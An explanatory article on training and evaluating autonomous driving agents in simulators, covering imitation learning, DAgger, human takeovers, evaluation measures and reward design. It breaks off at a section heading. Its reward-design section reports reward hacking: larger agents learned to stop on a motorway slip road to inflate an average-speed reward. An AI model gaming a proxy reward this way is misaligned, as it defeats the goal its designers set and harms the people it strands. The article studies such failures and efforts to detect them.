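# Corrective feedback and human-aligned behaviour in autonomous driving simulators

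## How driving agents are trained and tested in simulators

A driving agent, also called a policy, is a learned program that maps what a car senses to steering, acceleration and braking, or to a path for the car to follow. Much of the training and testing happens in simulators, which are programs that model a car, a road and the traffic around it. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the most widely used simulators, gives the practical reasons. Running even one robotic car takes a lot of money and staff, a single car meets too few rare events, and nobody can safely stage a child running into the road.

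An agent trained this way can reach its destination and still drive in ways that people find dangerous, strange or unwanted. A person watching the agent can try to correct this behaviour. Corrective feedback is information from a supervisor about what the agent did wrong in a situation it reached itself, often with the right action.

### One turn of the loop

All the training and testing described here happens in a loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, the simulator advances the world by one small step, and the agent receives the next observation. MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), is a good example because research on human corrections uses it repeatedly.

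MetaDrive's default observation is a list of 259 numbers. According to MetaDrive's *Observation* page, 240 of them come from simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres. Each gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, scaled between 0 and 1, so an obstacle 10 metres away appears as 0.2. The beams measure only distance, so the list does not show whether an obstacle is a lorry or a traffic cone. The other 19 numbers describe the car and its route. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used the same layout with fewer beams, counts nine for the car's own state (speed, heading, steering, distance to the road's edges) and ten for navigation, which locate the next checkpoints along the route.

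The agent turns these 259 numbers into two, each between -1 and 1. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy* page, the simulator multiplies the first number by the car's maximum steering angle and applies the second as engine force if it is positive or as braking if it is negative. An output of (0.5, -0.2) means half of full steering to the left and a fifth of full braking. A physics engine applies the forces to the wheels, every other vehicle moves according to its own program, and the simulator checks for collisions and computes a new list of 259 numbers. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), ten such steps make one second of driving. The run, or episode, ends when the car arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time.

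### Learning from recordings and learning from rewards

Imitation learning trains the agent to reproduce the recorded actions of a skilled driver. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data is a set of pairs: what the driver's car sensed, and what the driver did. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write it, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

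(1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i),

where s_i is a recorded situation, a_i the driver's action in it, π_θ(s_i) the agent's action in the same situation, and ℓ a measure of the difference, typically the squared difference for steering and pedals. The agent copies whatever the recordings contain. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals, kept below 60 km/h and tried not to hit anyone, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. Nothing in such data could teach an agent to stop at a red light.

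Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The agent tries actions, the simulator gives it a numerical reward at each step, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Someone has to specify the reward. MetaDrive's default, described on its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page, gives one point per metre of progress along the lane and up to a tenth of a point per step for speed. It then adds 10 points for arriving or subtracts 5 for crashing or leaving the road. A crash therefore cancels out about five metres of progress, though it also ends the episode and any chance of further reward. Hand-written rewards have their own faults, and reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agent for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving,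 and considered that little.

Many current systems use both. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage pattern in which imitation gives the agent basic competence and a later stage refines it with rewards, comparisons between behaviours, or a stronger teacher's actions.

### How small errors grow

Recordings of human driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, and this weakness of imitation explains much of the interest in corrections. A skilled driver stays near the middle of the lane and seldom has to steer back to it, so nearly all the recorded situations have the car near the middle. If an agent copies the driver almost perfectly but steers a fraction of a degree too far to the right, the car is soon 20 centimetres off centre, in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings. The agent's next action is then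 a little worse, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Yang and colleagues use the same example, which ends with the car outside the drivable area. The mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it drives differently is called distribution shift. As an early remedy, Dosovitskiy and colleagues injected noise while their human drivers drove, so that the data included some recoveries.

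Cai and colleagues recorded 20,000 steps of human driving in MetaDrive, a little over half an hour, from a person who reached the destination 95 per cent of the time. The agent trained to clone this driving never reached the destination and covered an average of 16 per cent of the route. Half an hour is not much data, and more might solve the problem.

Results with far more data suggest that imitation alone is not enough for long drives. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent by imitation on 3.1 million recorded moments, about 215 hours of driving, and tested it in CARLA on 36 routes of one to two kilometres. It failed every one. After further training by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the agent faced the consequences of its own mistakes, it completed 25 per cent of them. Reducing distribution shift may not account for all of that gain, because the extra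 training also changed the agent's objective from resembling a driver to earning reward. Part of the failure on long routes also comes from the number of dangerous scenarios they contain, which is between 5 and 21. SimLingo, another agent trained by imitation, failed all the long routes too, but succeeded on 67 per cent of another CARLA test whose routes are only 150 metres long and contain one such scenario each. An agent that survives each scenario two times in three, independently of the others, will get through five in a row about one time in seven, and through 21 almost never.

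### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop tests cannot reveal distribution shift because the agent never drives. It receives recorded observations, and the tester compares its plans with what the recorded driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. Bench2Drive, the CARLA test with the 150-metre routes, includes both. *iPad* (2025) describes the benchmark's open-loop score as the average distance between the agent's planned path and the expert's over the next two seconds. The closed-loop score comes from having the agent drive the routes.

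Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree in either direction. An agent whose plan is always 20 centimetres to the right of the recorded path scores well throughout an open-loop test, because each new observation comes from the recording and puts the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the same agent may end up on the pavement. Conversely, an agent that waits behind a parked van where the recorded driver pulled out around it scores badly in an open-loop test because its plan is metres away from the recording, even though the plan is safe. Distance also does not capture driving style, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, two paths can be equally far from the expert's while one is smooth and the other full of hard braking.

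Even by open-loop measures, an agent that stays closer to the recorded path is not always safer. Shi and colleagues compare agents on nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives, by distance from the recorded path and by how often the planned path would hit something. Their own agent stays closer to the recorded path than a rival called Senna (0.49 metres on average against 0.59), but has a collision rate about two-thirds higher. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the *Bench2Drive* benchmark because most of the field was still testing in open loop, which they thought could not fully reflect driving performance.

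Closed-loop testing is a better guide than open-loop testing to whether an agent can drive, but its results are only as reliable as the simulated world's reactions are realistic. Simulators differ a good deal in which parts of the world they model carefully.

### What each kind of simulator makes real

MetaDrive can generate endless maps procedurally. A program picks a random road block (a straight, a curve, a roundabout, a junction), varies its shape and number of lanes, and attaches it to an open end of the map. If the new block overlaps an old one, the program discards it and tries again. The physics is fairly realistic and models each vehicle's friction and suspension. Li and colleagues gave up photorealism for speed, and the simulator runs at about 300 frames a second on an ordinary computer. The other cars follow a fixed rule for keeping their distance and changing lanes.

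Li and colleagues found that agents trained on a single map did much worse on new ones, and that the gap closed as the number of training maps grew. However, adding more generated maps did not help on scenes imported from real recordings. Tests on new maps are valid only if those maps were not used in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that a default setting in MetaDrive keeps only 100 scenarios and matches each test number to one of them by its remainder after division by 100. Test maps 10,000 to 10,019 are therefore the same as maps 0 to 19, which were in the training set.

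CARLA is designed to look realistic. Digital artists built its towns by hand on a commercial game engine, with weather, changing light, pedestrians and simulated cameras, so an agent can learn to drive from images as a real car might. Its drivers and pedestrians behave less realistically. In the 2017 version, a basic controller made cars follow lanes and obey traffic lights, and a pedestrian struck by a car vanished and was replaced by another elsewhere. CARLA is also demanding to run. Shi and colleagues report that one copy uses about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory and often crashes during training.

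Bench2Drive's closed-loop test uses 220 short routes across CARLA's towns. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists four measures. The success rate is the share of routes finished without an infraction, the driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, and two further scores cover smoothness and speed relative to nearby traffic. The best agent in Shi and colleagues' comparison, their own, reaches a success rate of 69.5 per cent. For anyone interested in human-like driving, it matters that the expert driver in the training set is a program, Think2Drive, rather than a person, and that agents have already seen the test towns during training, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) notes.

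Simulators built on traffic logs start from recordings of real roads. The best known are nuPlan, from Motional, and Waymax, from Waymo. The road layout and the recorded movements of everyone on it are real, but the agent usually receives positions and shapes instead of camera images. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* notes that real-data benchmarks in general either test in open loop or test planning in closed loop without testing perception. Replayed traffic also doesn't react when the agent departs from what the recorded driver did. If the agent brakes where that driver kept going, the replayed car behind does not slow down and may hit it. *DriveE2E* (2025), which replays 800 recorded traffic scenes inside CARLA, lists this as a limitation of its own design. The usual fix is to have a rule control the other cars after the first moment, as MetaDrive can with imported recordings.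 The cars then react, but their movements are no longer the recorded ones.

Gaussian splatting produces camera images that look real or nearly real. Software fits a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs in three-dimensional space to video from an actual drive, adjusting the blobs until the cloud reproduces the recorded images when viewed from the recorded camera positions. A virtual camera can then move through the scene and show views the real car never had. Shi and colleagues mention RAD, a system that does reinforcement learning in such scenes. The images are most reliable near the path the real car drove, since no camera recorded the view from far to the side. The technique supplies only images, so the behaviour of other road users has to come from a log or a model, as in other simulators.

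All these simulators are weak at modelling other road users. Rahmani and colleagues argue that rule-based driver models reproduce aggregate traffic but don't capture well how individual drivers differ and adapt to one another. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to merge politely or leave a cyclist enough room.

### The forms of corrective feedback

A demonstration recorded in advance shows good driving in situations the demonstrator encountered. The demonstrator has never seen the agent and cannot know where it will go wrong. Corrective feedback, by contrast, responds to the agent's own driving.

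The most direct form of corrective feedback is the takeover, or intervention, in which the supervisor seizes control and drives until the situation is safe. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a person holding a gamepad watched the simulated car on a screen. The display drew the path the car would follow over the next second if the agent kept to its current action, and the person took over if that path led to trouble. Like a demonstration, a takeover shows the right action, but it does so in a situation the agent reached by itself, which recorded data sets tend not to cover. It also marks the agent's intended action as bad. When the supervisor does not intervene, this suggests that the driving was acceptable, or at least that the supervisor did not object in time. Takeovers require considerable work from the supervisor. Across the methods that Cai and colleagues tested with a human supervisor,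 the takeover rate, which is the share of time steps in which the supervisor is in control, ranged from 29 to 69 per cent over the whole of training.

Comparing options is easier for people than demonstrating good driving. The supervisor picks the better of two paths or actions for the same situation, which someone who could not have driven either may still be able to do. Yang and colleagues think comparisons suit driving because the question is often which of several workable paths is most appropriate. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison may contain no good action.

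A supervisor can rate a single drive, say three out of five for comfort. The score does not show which moment lost the points or what the agent should have done, and two people may score the same drive differently. A verbal comment such as "you braked too late for the crossing" gives the reason and may apply well beyond the drive that prompted it. But something must translate the words into different steering and braking, whereas a demonstration already consists of actions.

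Collecting any of this live requires a simulator that a person can control. MetaDrive accepts a keyboard, a steering wheel or a gamepad, and one key switches to manual control. Bi and Wang (2026) argue in *CommonRoad-Game* that many platforms lack a proper real-time interface for people, and that MetaDrive itself suits large-scale training better than controlled studies with human participants. Because people are also slow and vary from one trial to the next, Cai and colleagues ran many of their experiments with a trained program in place of a person. It takes over whenever the predicted path includes a crash, leaves the road or is too slow. Unlike a person, the program does not get bored or look away, so results obtained with it are weaker evidence about human supervisors.

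## What counts as human-aligned driving and how it is measured

A supervisor who takes over, or who rates a drive two out of five, is applying some standard of good driving. "Human-aligned" can refer to at least four standards: the agent completes the trip safely and lawfully, drives like the human drivers in recorded data, moves in ways that other road users can anticipate, or does what its supervisor or passenger wants. One drive can meet all four on an empty road with a relaxed passenger, but the standards often conflict.

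### Where the four meanings come apart

On a road where most drivers go 10 km/h over the limit, an agent can't both match recorded human driving and obey the law. Matching human driving can also mean reproducing accidents. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public competition for simulated traffic, points out that real roads contain distracted drivers, so realistic simulated drivers should sometimes crash. That makes sense for background traffic, but not for a car carrying passengers.

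A car can drive safely and lawfully and still obstruct other traffic, for example by waiting at the end of a slip road for a ten-second gap while a queue grows behind it. Training on takeovers can produce agents that are over-cautious in this way.

Predictability is how well people can anticipate a vehicle's motion. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers usually assess it with human observers, and they can also compare the vehicle's paths with large collections of human driving. The comparison is convenient, but it measures predictability only indirectly, through resemblance to human driving. Recordings of human driving include surprising moves, such as a driver swerving across two lanes to catch an exit, and a vehicle can be predictable even if it drives unlike the cars around it, as a bus does when it pulls in at every stop. Agents that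 train among copies of themselves can avoid collisions and still follow conventions that no human driver expects.

A passenger's wishes can differ from what safety requires and from what other people want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who has seen the need to slow down but brakes later than the passenger would like. The car is never in danger, but the passenger is briefly uneasy because they can't tell whether the driver has noticed. A passenger who is late for work may also want the car to tailgate, even though nobody else wants it to.

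### The measures in use

| Measure | Definition | Meaning it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of trips that reach the destination, in some tests only if free of infractions | Safe and lawful completion |
| Route completion | Share of the route covered before the run ends | Completion alone |
| Safety violations | Count or rate of collisions, departures from the road and similar events | Safety and lawfulness |
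| CARLA's driving score | Route completion, reduced by a penalty for each infraction | Safe and lawful completion |
| Average displacement error | Mean distance between the agent's path and the recorded one at matching moments | Resemblance to one recorded drive |
| Realism score | How probable the simulated drives make the recorded behaviour | Resemblance to human traffic in general |
| Takeover rate | Share of time steps in which the supervisor is in control | The supervisor's wishes |
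| Human ratings | Scores or choices from people who view a drive or a planned path | The raters' wishes, within their instructions |

None of these measures predictability directly. That would take people who watch the car and say what they think it will do next.

Success rates from different studies may not be comparable. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) defines success as reaching the target position within 91 time steps and reports collisions and departures from the road as separate percentages, whereas Bench2Drive's success rate already accounts for both.

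Completion and safety mean little when reported alone. Montali and colleagues note that simulated cars can achieve a zero collision rate by standing still. Average progress can also mislead. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never sets off on the others. Both cover 50 per cent of the distance on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

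CARLA's driving score multiplies a measure of progress by a measure of safety. Suppose a collision multiplies the score by 0.6. An agent that hits a car and then finishes the route scores 60 out of 100, the same as an agent that drives 60 per cent of the route cleanly and stops. Treating those two drives as equally bad is a value judgement built into the multiplier. Scores also depend on the rules for ending a run. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, stop each Bench2Drive route at the first collision, whereas the original test continues, so scores from the two versions should not be compared.

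### Half a metre to the side, three metres short

Average displacement error has a simple formula,

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − h_t‖,

where p_t is the agent's planned position at moment t, h_t is the human's recorded position at the same moment, and T is the number of moments compared. The formula contains no other cars, kerbs or pedestrians.

Displacement error, the average distance between an agent's planned positions and a human driver's, can be lower for a path that causes a collision than for a safe one. Suppose a person drives down a narrow street at 3 metres per second and passes a parked car with 40 centimetres to spare. The tester compares positions every half second for two seconds. One agent plans the same speed but half a metre closer to the parked car. Its error is 0.5 metres at every point, and it scrapes the car. Another agent stays on the human's line but brakes gently and stops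 after 3 metres, while the human travels 6. It hits nothing and is safe, provided nobody is close behind. Its errors are 0.19, 0.75, 1.69 and 3 metres, which average 1.41 metres, almost three times the first agent's error.

This happens because one recording shows only one of several acceptable ways to drive, and because a one-metre error sideways matters much more than a one-metre error along the lane. Many testers compute collisions separately, but displacement error still measures only how closely the agent copied one recorded drive.

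### Resembling traffic in general

Montali and colleagues designed their realism score to avoid relying on a single path. Entrants receive about a second of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The organisers then measure nine quantities for each road user. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three concern other road users (distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision), and two concern the map (distance to the road's edge, departures from the road). For each quantity, they build a histogram from the 32 simulations and find the probability it assigns to what the real road user did. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and departures from the road count double, so together they make up 4/11 of the total weight.

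Submitting the real recording 32 times scores 0.722, which serves as a practical ceiling. In 2023 the winning entry scored 0.645, and cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287. The winner's cars were on average 3.9 metres from their recorded positions. A baseline that repeated its single most likely forecast 32 times got closer, at 2.5 metres, but scored only 0.575 because its identical forecasts didn't reflect how much real drivers vary.

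Errors in the recordings carry over into a realism score. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise makes the human's car appear to hit the edge of the road. Agents that reproduced this false collision could score higher than agents that stayed on the road. The organisers have since indicated that they would revise the scoring.

### Asking people

Ratings can cover things that distances leave out. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations from Waymo's logs, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture in the road. For a critical moment in each, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and could deduct more when faults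 coincided. Before any extra deductions, a path therefore loses two points for a near-miss, the same as for unnecessary braking and inefficiency combined.

Xu and colleagues score a new agent by finding a rated path close to the agent's plan. A plan within a set tolerance of that path gets the path's full score, a plan outside it gets less, and no plan gets below 4. Across 19 entries to their competition, this score was only loosely related to displacement error. One entry had among the smallest errors but a worse score than most, and another had larger errors than many but one of the best scores.

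The tolerance reintroduces some of the problem with using distances. It depends on speed, and at 3 metres per second it is about 58 centimetres to either side for the position three seconds ahead. A plan that passes half a metre closer to the parked car than a path raters scored 10 would therefore also score 10, even if it scraped the car.

Other researchers use people's choices to test the automatic measures. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected ambiguous scenes in which rule-based scores miss the context and disagree with experts. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that reasonably puts two wheels off the road to avoid an emergency, which a rule-based score penalises heavily. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs of paths from the *DriveCritic* collection and counts how often a measure gives the higher score to the preferred path. GPT-4 made the initial choices, people verified them, and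 the researchers removed pairs without a clear winner. High agreement on the remaining pairs may not carry over to scenes where people are unsure.

Takeover rate also reflects human judgement, but it depends on the supervisor as much as on the agent, since a nervous supervisor takes over more often from the same car. Knox and colleagues discuss the road-test equivalent, miles driven per disengagement, which companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes control. Cautious safety drivers lower the miles per disengagement but raise the miles per collision by preventing crashes. The figure also does not reflect how difficult the roads were or what would have happened without the takeover.

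### Personal driving style as a target

If human-aligned driving means driving the way the passenger wants, it differs from person to person. Wang and colleagues had thirty people drive the same twenty CARLA scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals, and fill in a questionnaire about their driving. Their agent receives a numerical summary of a person's answers, which is trained to match how that person drives. It also accepts instructions such as "I'm in a rush". During training, each instruction changes the reward's weights on safety, speed and comfort. A language model proposes these weights and experts review them.

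Wang and colleagues sorted the drivers into clusters by their recordings and tested whether the agent's drives fell into the right cluster. Of 12 test drives per person, 11 did for each of two drivers from the training data, and 10 did for each of two new drivers. With an earlier method, only 3 to 7 did. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the agent's driving was to each person's own, and the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. The styles are therefore recognisable, at least for these four people. But people may not want a car to drive the way they do, since someone who brakes late at the wheel may hate it as a passenger.

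The agent was less successful at completing drives safely when passengers asked for aggressive driving. Its driving score was 79.5 under aggressive instructions and 82.7 under conservative ones, and its success rates were 67.4 and 71.6 per cent respectively. In emergency-braking scenes with one driver's profile, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score from 95 to 84.

Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) object in *PersonaDrive* that Drive My Way never recorded anyone who had been told to drive in a given style. They had 15 people drive each route three times. In the conservative run, participants kept their speed low and yielded whenever possible. In the aggressive run, they drove as fast as they could without crashing, tailgated, and cut off merging vehicles. Mean speed rose from 9.8 miles per hour in the conservative run to 17.5 in the aggressive run. At each step, the PersonaDrive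 agent finds the two moments most similar to its current situation in the recordings for the chosen style and uses them as examples for planning.

Its driving score hardly changed with style (89.6 conservative, 88.7 aggressive), but this is limited evidence that style and safety don't conflict. The agent's speed rose by only 20 per cent from conservative to aggressive, whereas the human drivers' rose by 79 per cent, and its aggressive average of 6.05 metres per second was below Drive My Way's conservative average of 6.18. CARLA's driving score also doesn't penalise tailgating unless it ends in a collision, so it captures little of how the aggressive agent treats other drivers.

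*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps safety and style apart by measuring them in sequence. It first discards every path that fails the safety and progress checks of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes. It then scores the style of the rest as

z = (agent's value − human's value) / σ,

where the value might be how jerky the driving is and σ is the spread across all the drivers compared. Zero means human-like, and a positive score means harsher driving or smaller gaps. Because σ depends on which agents are in the comparison, scores from different studies don't share a scale.

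### Why writing the goal as a reward fails

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to combine these criteria into one number per time step, the reward. Knox and colleagues list what it should cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. The designer must measure each item and decide how to weigh it against the others. Training will worsen anything the reward omits if doing so slightly improves something it includes.

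Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and devised eight sanity checks for their rewards. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one described its training problem completely.

One check is whether any rewards encourage a way of driving rather than a result. At least 13 of the 19 papers used such rewards, for example for staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

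Another check is whether a reward function scores a parked car above one that drives well but crashes halfway, as any sensible person would. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine the crash earned the higher one. MetaDrive's default reward also fails this check, giving at least 95 points to a car that crashes halfway along a 200-metre route and none to a parked car.

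A reward can pass that check and still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the two are equal when

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is the total reward for a trip. Take a 10-kilometre trip worth 100 points if it succeeds, −900 if it ends in a crash, and 0 if the car never leaves. The penalty looks severe, but the equation gives p = 0.9, or nine successes for every crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, that is one collision every 95 kilometres. Any agent that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

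By a rough estimate, an agent could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still meet the standard set by the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the trade-offs their agents learned from were somewhat different. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap.

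Designers have a practical reason to use lenient penalties, because an agent that still drives badly may learn from a realistic penalty never to move, and then learn nothing else. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value. Instead, designers mostly adjusted the reward until the agent's behaviour looked right. All eight teams that described their process did this, which ties the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training.

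Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, show what can happen when the agent becomes more capable. In one experiment, simulated cars join a motorway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controls most of them, and the learning agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The real goal is a short average journey time, but the agent is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

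Agents with small neural networks merged and slightly slowed the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. If 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 23.75 metres per second. If letting the last car in slows all 20 to 22 metres per second, the average is lower, so stopping earns more reward even though the people on the slip road never arrive. A collision count would not reveal this problem because the stationary car has hit nobody.

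Past a certain network size, the agent abruptly switched from merging to stopping, so tests on smaller agents would not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. In this experiment, their best detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks, only one of which was driving. Five of the rewards led to worse results on the real goal, and the other four did not.

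Later work has moved away from defining good driving through a hand-written reward alone. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) returns to the slip road, where the car again stops indefinitely, but starts with an agent that has learned to imitate a model of human driving. Researchers can use this agent's ordinary driving as a reference for judging or limiting the behaviour that the reward produces. Others put human judgement into the reward. In Xu and colleagues' competition, an agent called Poutine trained with the raters' score as its reward and reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, which trained on displacement error, reached 7.56, though the two also differed in their training data. The competition ranked entries by the same score that Poutine had trained on, so the result cannot show whether Poutine drives better or has learned to exploit gaps in what the score measures.

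### When test scenes repeat training scenes

*Seeing Before Colliding* compares a standard safety method with a new one that adds warnings from a model that links images to text. It measures the catastrophe rate, the share of runs in which the accumulated safety cost exceeds four times the permitted budget. MetaDrive's default of 100 scenarios made the result confusing because it causes supposedly new test maps to repeat training maps. Both methods had a catastrophe rate of about 40 per cent, which suggested that the warnings were useless.

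The researchers raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 and tested again.

| MetaDrive difficulty | Standard method | With image-based warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% |

Only the difference at medium difficulty is statistically clear, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 26 percentage points. Repeated scenes usually make an agent look better than it is. Here the standard method's rate was no higher after the change. The main effect was that a difference between the methods appeared in one of three settings.

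The fix is doubtful because dividing 10,000 by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, just as dividing it by 100 does. By the researchers' formula, test maps 10,000 to 10,019 would still be maps 0 to 19. The fix did enlarge the pool of training scenarios from 100 to 10,000, so an agent meets any particular one far less often and may never meet it. Unless the training maps came from a separate range, the corrected figures describe scenes that the agents had rarely or never seen, so some may not have been new.

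## Copying the human's corrections

The most direct way to use a correction is to add it to the original recordings and train the agent to imitate both.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the agent learns to copy the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
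2. The agent drives. For each situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
3. These pairs of situation and action join all the data from earlier rounds.
4. A new agent trains on the whole collection and drives in the next round.

After the last round, the designer keeps the agent that did best in validation. DAgger also has an optional setting, β, the probability that the car follows the expert's action instead of the agent's at a given step. Designers can start with a high β and lower it each round, so that a poor early agent does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

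Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. The agent steered from a shrunken image of the game while a person supplied the correct joystick positions. An agent trained only to copy the person's laps did not fall less often when given more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

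### How errors grow with trip length

Suppose that a clone departs from the expert's action with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. The trip lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the clone's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of trip length:

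extra cost of cloning ≤ T²ε.

The square appears because a longer trip has more steps at which the agent can slip, and each slip can spoil more remaining steps. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved a bound that grows only linearly:

extra cost of DAgger ≤ uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert drives from then on.

With an error rate of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps (100 seconds of driving in MetaDrive), the bound for cloning is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100. The bound for DAgger, with u = 1 and ignoring the constant, is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. In both cases the chance of making at least one error is about one in ten. An agent that recovers at once loses one step when it errs, while a clone that never recovers loses half the trip on average, or 500 steps, for an expected loss of about 50 steps.

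DAgger's advantage depends on u. If the car takes 20 steps to return to its lane after a slip, DAgger's bound rises to 2. If a slip puts the car into a wall, u can approach 1,000, which brings the bound back to about 100. Also, ε for cloning is the error on the expert's route, whereas ε for DAgger is the error over the more varied situations that successive agents reach, where 0.0001 is harder to achieve.

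Later work has weakened the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the agent more when it assigned a lower probability to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the agent uses one policy throughout the trip, the bound for cloning also grows linearly with the trip's length. Querying the expert during the agent's drives then brings no general improvement without further assumptions. Human drivers vary, and for such experts quadratic growth can be unavoidable, but querying does not remove it in general. Foster and colleagues accept that interactive methods may still help in practice and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why. The case for corrections in driving therefore rests mainly on experiments.

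### Why people label badly without the wheel

In DAgger's second step, a person has to steer a car that does not respond. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing what the car does and adjusting. If the agent has full control, the person gets no feedback on their steering. If control switches back and forth at random, as it does when β is above zero, the car seems to respond late. People then tend to overcorrect, and the agent learns the overcorrections.

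Labelling a recording afterwards avoids the unresponsive wheel but takes a lot of work. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that 30 seconds of robot control at 20 actions per second needs 600 labels, and a person has to estimate each one without feeling its effect.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) replaces labelling with takeovers. The supervisor decides when to take over and when to return control, and only the supervisor's driving is added to the training data. The supervisor can steer normally but must spot danger and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people cannot do that.

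Their driving task was a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, placed in a random lane. The agent received its position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane. It chose a steering angle and a speed. All the agents started from a clone trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions. Five further rounds each added about 2,000 actions, collected through DAgger, HG-DAgger or additional ordinary demonstrations.

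In simulation, HG-DAgger's agent learned faster and more steadily. DAgger's agent became unstable in later rounds, as it took more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to degrade the person's labels, though they did not test this separately.

They then repeated the training on a real car with simulated obstacles. One person watched the road as safety driver, while another saw the obstacles on a display and used a second steering wheel and pedals. On five test layouts, the clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's agent left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21 per cent closer to the human's than DAgger's, by a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs.

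The published rates imply that the clone and DAgger's agent each drove only about a kilometre. An agent that averages one collision per kilometre has more than a one-in-three chance of driving a kilometre without a collision, so the difference in collisions is very weak evidence. The clone's six departures from the road are more informative. Kelly and colleagues treat the results on the car as grounds for further tests.

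### Giving rare rescues more weight

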